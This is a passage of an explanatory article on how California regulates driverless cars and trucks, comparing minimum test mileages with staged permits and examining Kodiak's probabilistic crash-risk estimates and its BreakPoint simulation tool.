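### Stages or minimum miles?

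The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) argued that California's 50,000-mile minimum doesn't offer "even the barest assurance of public safety". It calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would cover that distance in 20 days. It also cited Cruise, which had tested for millions of miles before one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

The authority wanted at least 1 million miles under each permit before a company could advance. A million miles without a police-reported crash would be just enough to show that a fleet has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. But even a fleet with half the human rate would have only a 19 percent chance of driving that far without one, so a sensible regulator would have to allow some crashes.

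The authority's stronger proposal was to expand in stages. A company's first permit would limit its fleet's size, area, hours, road types and weather, and the company would earn broader permits by meeting standards for crashes, injuries, deaths and stranded vehicles. The authority recognised that serious events would become frequent enough to assess only after deployment. Like confidence bootstrapping, staging limits how many people an unsafe system can hurt while that evidence accumulates.

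The authority also wanted to require the department to act whenever a company's monthly reports showed that it had exceeded a standard. This would often penalize small fleets for bad luck. Suppose a company drives 500,000 miles a month, crashes as often as human drivers and faces a limit of twice the human rate. Four crashes in a month would put it over the limit, and by chance it would have a month with four or more about once a year. Measuring over a longer period would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems.

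Industry groups object to minimum mileages for a different reason. Commenting on a revised draft, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) complained that another 250,000 miles of testing would be triggered by changes that "seem arbitrary", such as altering operating hours or adding a few local roads. The complaint is fair for a few similar streets, where so much testing would reveal little, but weaker for hours, since a car that drives well by day may not do so in the dark. The department kept both new areas and new hours on its list of changes that trigger more testing.

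Liu and colleagues consider testing by mileage alone impractical and want an outside body to run tests like the ones they gave Autoware. They cite research that found that over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which supports testing ordinary driving skills as well as rare situations. Tests like those given to Autoware could also have a pass mark, unlike a minimum mileage.

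Others want California to withdraw its truck rules altogether. The Teamsters union sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in August 2026 (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, the truck companies Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits under the rules (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

### Kodiak's calculation

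Kodiak says it can estimate crash risk without driving enormous distances. Smith, in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, an article on Kodiak's website, describes a probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the aerospace and nuclear industries. For each type of scenario, the company estimates three things and combines them:

rate of severe crashes = encounters per mile × chance of a collision per encounter × chance that the collision is severe

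Adding up the results for all scenarios gives a rate to compare with that of human drivers. Kodiak uses Bayesian methods to update the estimates and show how uncertain they are. Smith says missing evidence counts against the truck.

Suppose a truck meets a stalled vehicle in its lane every 5,000 miles, hits one in 200,000 of them, and a quarter of those collisions are severe. Stalled vehicles would then cause one severe crash per 4 billion miles. Driving can soon establish how often they appear. But showing by driving alone that the truck hits no more than one in 200,000 would take about 600,000 encounters without a collision, or 3 billion miles. Most of the evidence for the collision rate must therefore come from simulation and analysis, and the estimate of severe crashes depends on how realistic they are.

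The sum also covers only scenarios on the company's list. To find others, Kodiak built BreakPoint, a tool that feeds realistic errors into the driving software in simulation and searches for combinations that cause a collision. It found, for example, that the truck could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles at industrial sites. Smith reports that BreakPoint found this error in minutes and that the error would have taken tens of thousands of miles to occur once on the road.

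That does save time, but the example doesn't show that the tool can find problems too rare for road testing. If the fault appeared once every 50,000 miles, it would occur about ten times in the 500,000 miles that California requires for one phase of truck testing. Engineers might not notice it every time, because misjudging a speed doesn't always cause a collision, and simulation could help them recognise it.

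Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak's safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93 percent complete and that the company expected to start service by the end of the year. The percentage presumably measures how much of the planned work Kodiak has finished, not the probability that the trucks are safe. The article gives no estimated crash rates. If Kodiak published estimates before the trucks began driving with no one on board, the trucks' mileage could show whether those estimates were right.
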